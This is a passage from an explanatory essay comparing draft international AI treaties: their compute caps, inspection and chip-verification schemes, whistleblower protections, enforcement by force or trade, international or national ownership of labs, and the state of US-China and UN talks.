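Leaving old models running also carries risk. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can do catastrophic harm merely by running, a treaty must control its use as well as its training, which would be more intrusive. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously require this. Given the cryptographic discoveries of 2026, a treaty signed now would probably need rules on use from the start.

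Better methods would also undermine the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall to a third each year. After three years, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. They therefore want states to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and to have a domestic agency that can punish people and organizations for doing it. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff.

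An American law of this kind would face a constitutional challenge. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the government could treat privately produced ideas as secret from the moment they are created. A ban on publishing better ways to train a language model would raise the same question about a technology with many more everyday uses.

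Companies could keep their chips, but within 120 days each state would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and make sure it was in a declared building under monitoring. Large data centers could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Smaller clusters over the limit might have to move into a large data center, and their owners would use them remotely. Sixteen H100s running efficiently would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a company could not realistically hide a banned run on a cluster within the limit.

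TSMC, which makes most of those chips, is in Taiwan, which probably could not join the treaty because most governments do not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspection through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

### Who would see the company's code

Scher and colleagues would allow supervised training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. The state would have to report each run beforehand, along with all the training code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve it in writing. A Chinese inspector could therefore block a training run in Texas, and Mistral would need both American and Chinese approval for one in France.

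The coalition's technical body must also give everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. That would reassure both governments but alarm the companies. The code might reveal methods that a company also used for its best models, even though inspectors are not allowed to take data out of the building and the models involved would be small by current standards.

The version on the book's website protects companies better. Staff of an international agency would review the planned training run, and the company could go ahead if they did not respond within 30 days. The agency would keep the details confidential unless it found a violation, so the US and Chinese governments would have to trust its staff to detect violations.

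Belfield's proposal would reveal even less. An inspector's computer could send a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data center. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The inspector would learn nothing about the content of the work. If inspectors visited at all, they might only check a sample of chips for tampering. The method is a promising way to detect large secret runs, but it would not show whether a declared model was dangerous.

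Scholefield and colleagues' draft treaty relies on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. The institutes would set the compute threshold, test models during training and decide whether the risk was acceptable. The British and American institutes have already jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But an institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country, so governments would have to accept one another's results. China, for example, would have to rely on an American institute's judgment of Anthropic's models. The British institute has said that current tests cannot certify a model as safe.

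### When a government takes its company's side

If a state discovers a training run above the cap, Scher and colleagues require it to stop the run and report it. Their text sets no penalty for the company, and its clause on domestic penalties mentions only banned research. A legislature would presumably add fines or prison terms for illegal training. Miotti leaves penalties to each state's regulations. Belfield proposes a more practical penalty, under which a company that refused oversight could not build up the chips it needed for its next model.

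Scher and colleagues also want employees to be able to report a company that is cheating with its government's help. Their draft would require members to forbid retaliation against whistleblowers, void any contract that requires their silence and offer them asylum. An engineer in San Francisco could report a secret project to the coalition without going through an American official. Miotti's draft also has a whistleblower clause, but it leaves the protections to each state.

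Suppose the American government defends an OpenAI project that China believes is illegal. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States could block both a short-notice inspection and a finding of violation, because the governing council begins with only the United States and China as members and both must agree. Chinese inspectors would still be at the declared data centers, so the veto would matter most for a hidden one. The council in *If Anyone Builds It* has 15 countries and can order an inspection by majority vote, with no vetoes. This makes the rule formally stronger but gives both great powers a reason not to sign.

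If diplomacy and sanctions fail, both versions allow a member to take "protective actions" on its own. It could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data center. The other members would agree beforehand not to treat this as aggression, and the council would review the action afterward. A private company's data center could become a military target because its government had failed to close it.

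The legal basis for this clause is weak. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except with the Security Council's authority or in self-defense "if an armed attack occurs," and it prevails over other treaties. Many lawyers accept self-defense against an imminent attack, but training a model is much further from an attack than that. A country outside the treaty would not have consented to the clause. Acting on the clause would also be dangerous between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues reply that states will act against a threat to their survival regardless of any treaty, and that a written rule makes the limits clearer.

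The Secure Chips Agreement uses trade instead of force. According to Belfield, many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, and the main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If those five agreed, they could refuse to sell to any state that let its companies avoid oversight. A state could not get around the refusal by stockpiling chips, because chips go out of date within a few years.

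The threat of losing chips, like the threat of losing a certificate, would do little to influence the United States or China. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defense and would hardly cut off its chips to punish OpenAI. Belfield points out that the agreement would at least give China a way to get the existing chip controls relaxed, but expects the agency to begin as a group of American allies without China.

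### The A-B-C case under two drafts

Suppose States A and C have joined the treaty but State B has not, and the company from State A trains its model in State B with 10²⁵ operations. That is ten times the cap in both Scher and colleagues' draft and Miotti's. The training would take about 29 days on 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, country A must prevent its company's training run in country B if the company is "within its jurisdiction" while working there. The company probably is, because it is A's national, but the draft does not define the term. Scher and colleagues address this problem in a note on the research ban, where they explain that every state involved is responsible when a company in one country hires someone in another to operate chips in a third. They should have put the same rule in the article on training.

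The coalition might learn of the run from an engineer in A or from a member's intelligence service. If A did nothing, C could complain, and A would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If A were the United States, it could then block any decision by the council. Under the treaty, C could legally attack the data center in B, even though B had never accepted the rule allowing this. A small country would be unlikely to try. B would find it hard to buy more chips, since members would normally refuse to sell to it.

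The case would be much easier if B had joined. Its 10,000 chips would be in a declared building with monitors on site, and the run could not start without someone noticing.

Miotti's treaty takes effect once any two states have ratified it, so A and C could bring it into force by themselves. A would then have to outlaw the training and enforce the law. But the treaty provides no inspectors. Its parties promise only to negotiate the creation of an agency, and A has to report only its own hardware. C might not learn about the training until the attack on its hospital. If A protected the company, C could negotiate or go to the Security Council, where A could veto a resolution if it were a permanent member.

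Miotti's text is stronger once the model exists. It requires A and C to ban possession and use of the model, so the company could not lawfully bring the weights home or sell access to customers in C. The company could still sell access from B to the rest of the world, and a criminal could attack the hospital from there. Neither draft has a rule on compensating the victims.

For a smaller run, Miotti's draft would be the stricter of the two. The same chips would finish a run of 5 × 10²¹ operations in about 21 minutes. Scher and colleagues' draft would not require the company to tell anyone about it, but Miotti's would require A to make the company show that it was following safety rules, such as outside audits or risk assessments.

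### International ownership

Another way to deal with the mismatch is to change who owns the technology. In early 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the American undersecretary of state, asked a group of advisers to design a system for controlling atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a government electricity company, led the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas.

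The Acheson-Lilienthal Report concluded that inspectors could not police rival national programs, because the same plants could produce fuel for power and material for bombs. It proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. Countries and private companies could do safer work under license. An enrichment plant built by anyone else would be a warning sign, whatever the stated reason for it. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its soil.

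Bernard Baruch took a revised plan to the United Nations that June. He had added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, and would not give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never put it into effect. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Private ownership played no part in this failure, since governments controlled the technology in both countries.

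In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager argue that self-regulation by companies is not enough when the rewards for dangerous behavior are large, and that national standards weaken when countries are racing. For powerful technologies with military uses, they find two international options with strong historical precedent. States can limit who has the technology and agree on rules for its use, or give an international body a monopoly on it.

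If only an international laboratory could legally carry out the largest training runs, inspectors would not have to decide whether such a run by a company was safe or properly licensed. Members would also have less reason to rush if they shared the results. Scholefield and colleagues describe several such proposals. One would reserve models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations for a "Multinational AGI Consortium." Another would set the threshold at 10²³ and forbid even the joint laboratory to exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Their own treaty makes no exception for an international laboratory.

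One objection is that a single body would hold the world's most powerful AI. If its managers misused the AI, or one country gained control of the body, nobody else would have a comparable system to resist with. Spreading the body's facilities among countries, as Lilienthal's group proposed for atomic plants, would help less with AI. A government could get the whole model by copying its weights, whereas seizing one enrichment plant would give it only a fraction of the world's capacity.

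The order of events would also be as contentious as it was in 1946. American companies would have to hand over their lead before the United States knew that China had no secret project, and China would have to stop its own work before it could be sure of equal access. Belfield thinks a joint American-Chinese laboratory is neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of its military value and the risk of theft.

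### National takeover

A government could instead take over its own country's laboratories. In China, the state already has great power over technology companies and might not need formal ownership. In the United States, Congress could authorize a takeover, and the Constitution would require fair compensation. A president probably could not order one alone. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so.

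Compensation would be expensive. A share sale in October 2025 valued OpenAI alone at $500 billion. The government would then have to pay for new data centers that investors now finance. In 2024 Belfield expected frontier training to become too expensive for almost any company, which would have made public money more necessary. Companies have been able to afford it so far, and Amazon alone planned to invest about $200 billion in 2026, much of it in AI.

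Researchers might also leave if they lost their shares or disliked working for the military. A government could try to avoid this by following the example of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The government owned the plants, but companies ran many of them. DuPont built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. However, DuPont did this during a world war and had no competing plutonium business to give up.

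Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. A national project ranks first for security against theft, but last for avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse by whoever controls it. Belfield prefers a partnership of the United States, its allies and the leading companies, modeled on the program that built the F-35 fighter, but ranks it last for feasibility. The rankings are one researcher's judgments, but they correctly separate protecting a model from theft and preventing its owner from misusing it, which advocates of a government takeover often combine.

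Neither a national nor an allied project would end the race with China. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AI as capable as people. A government takeover of AI companies for that purpose would widen the political gap between the United States and China. A treaty partner might even prefer that the companies stay private, because their employees can resign and talk to reporters more easily than people with security clearances can.

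### Where the talks stand

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government can keep that promise without asking companies to do anything. The dialogue and incident channel that the two countries set up in September 2026 relate more directly to the companies' work, but neither government has published a text that would limit a training run.

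In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first dialogue scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. Both cover only non-military AI. The panel writes assessments and the chairs of each dialogue write a summary, so companies can attend the dialogues without taking on new duties. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, that would emphasize sharing the technology more than restricting it.

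Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons were due to finish in 2026. Their draft text would impose duties on states and concerns weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. It could affect a company that sells drones to an army, but not one that trains a general-purpose model.

The American-Chinese incident channel may raise the question of companies' duties sooner than a treaty does, because a government can report only the accidents it knows about. California's SB 53 contains the clearest legal duty in the United States to report a serious AI accident, but those reports go to the state government, which has no part in the talks with China.
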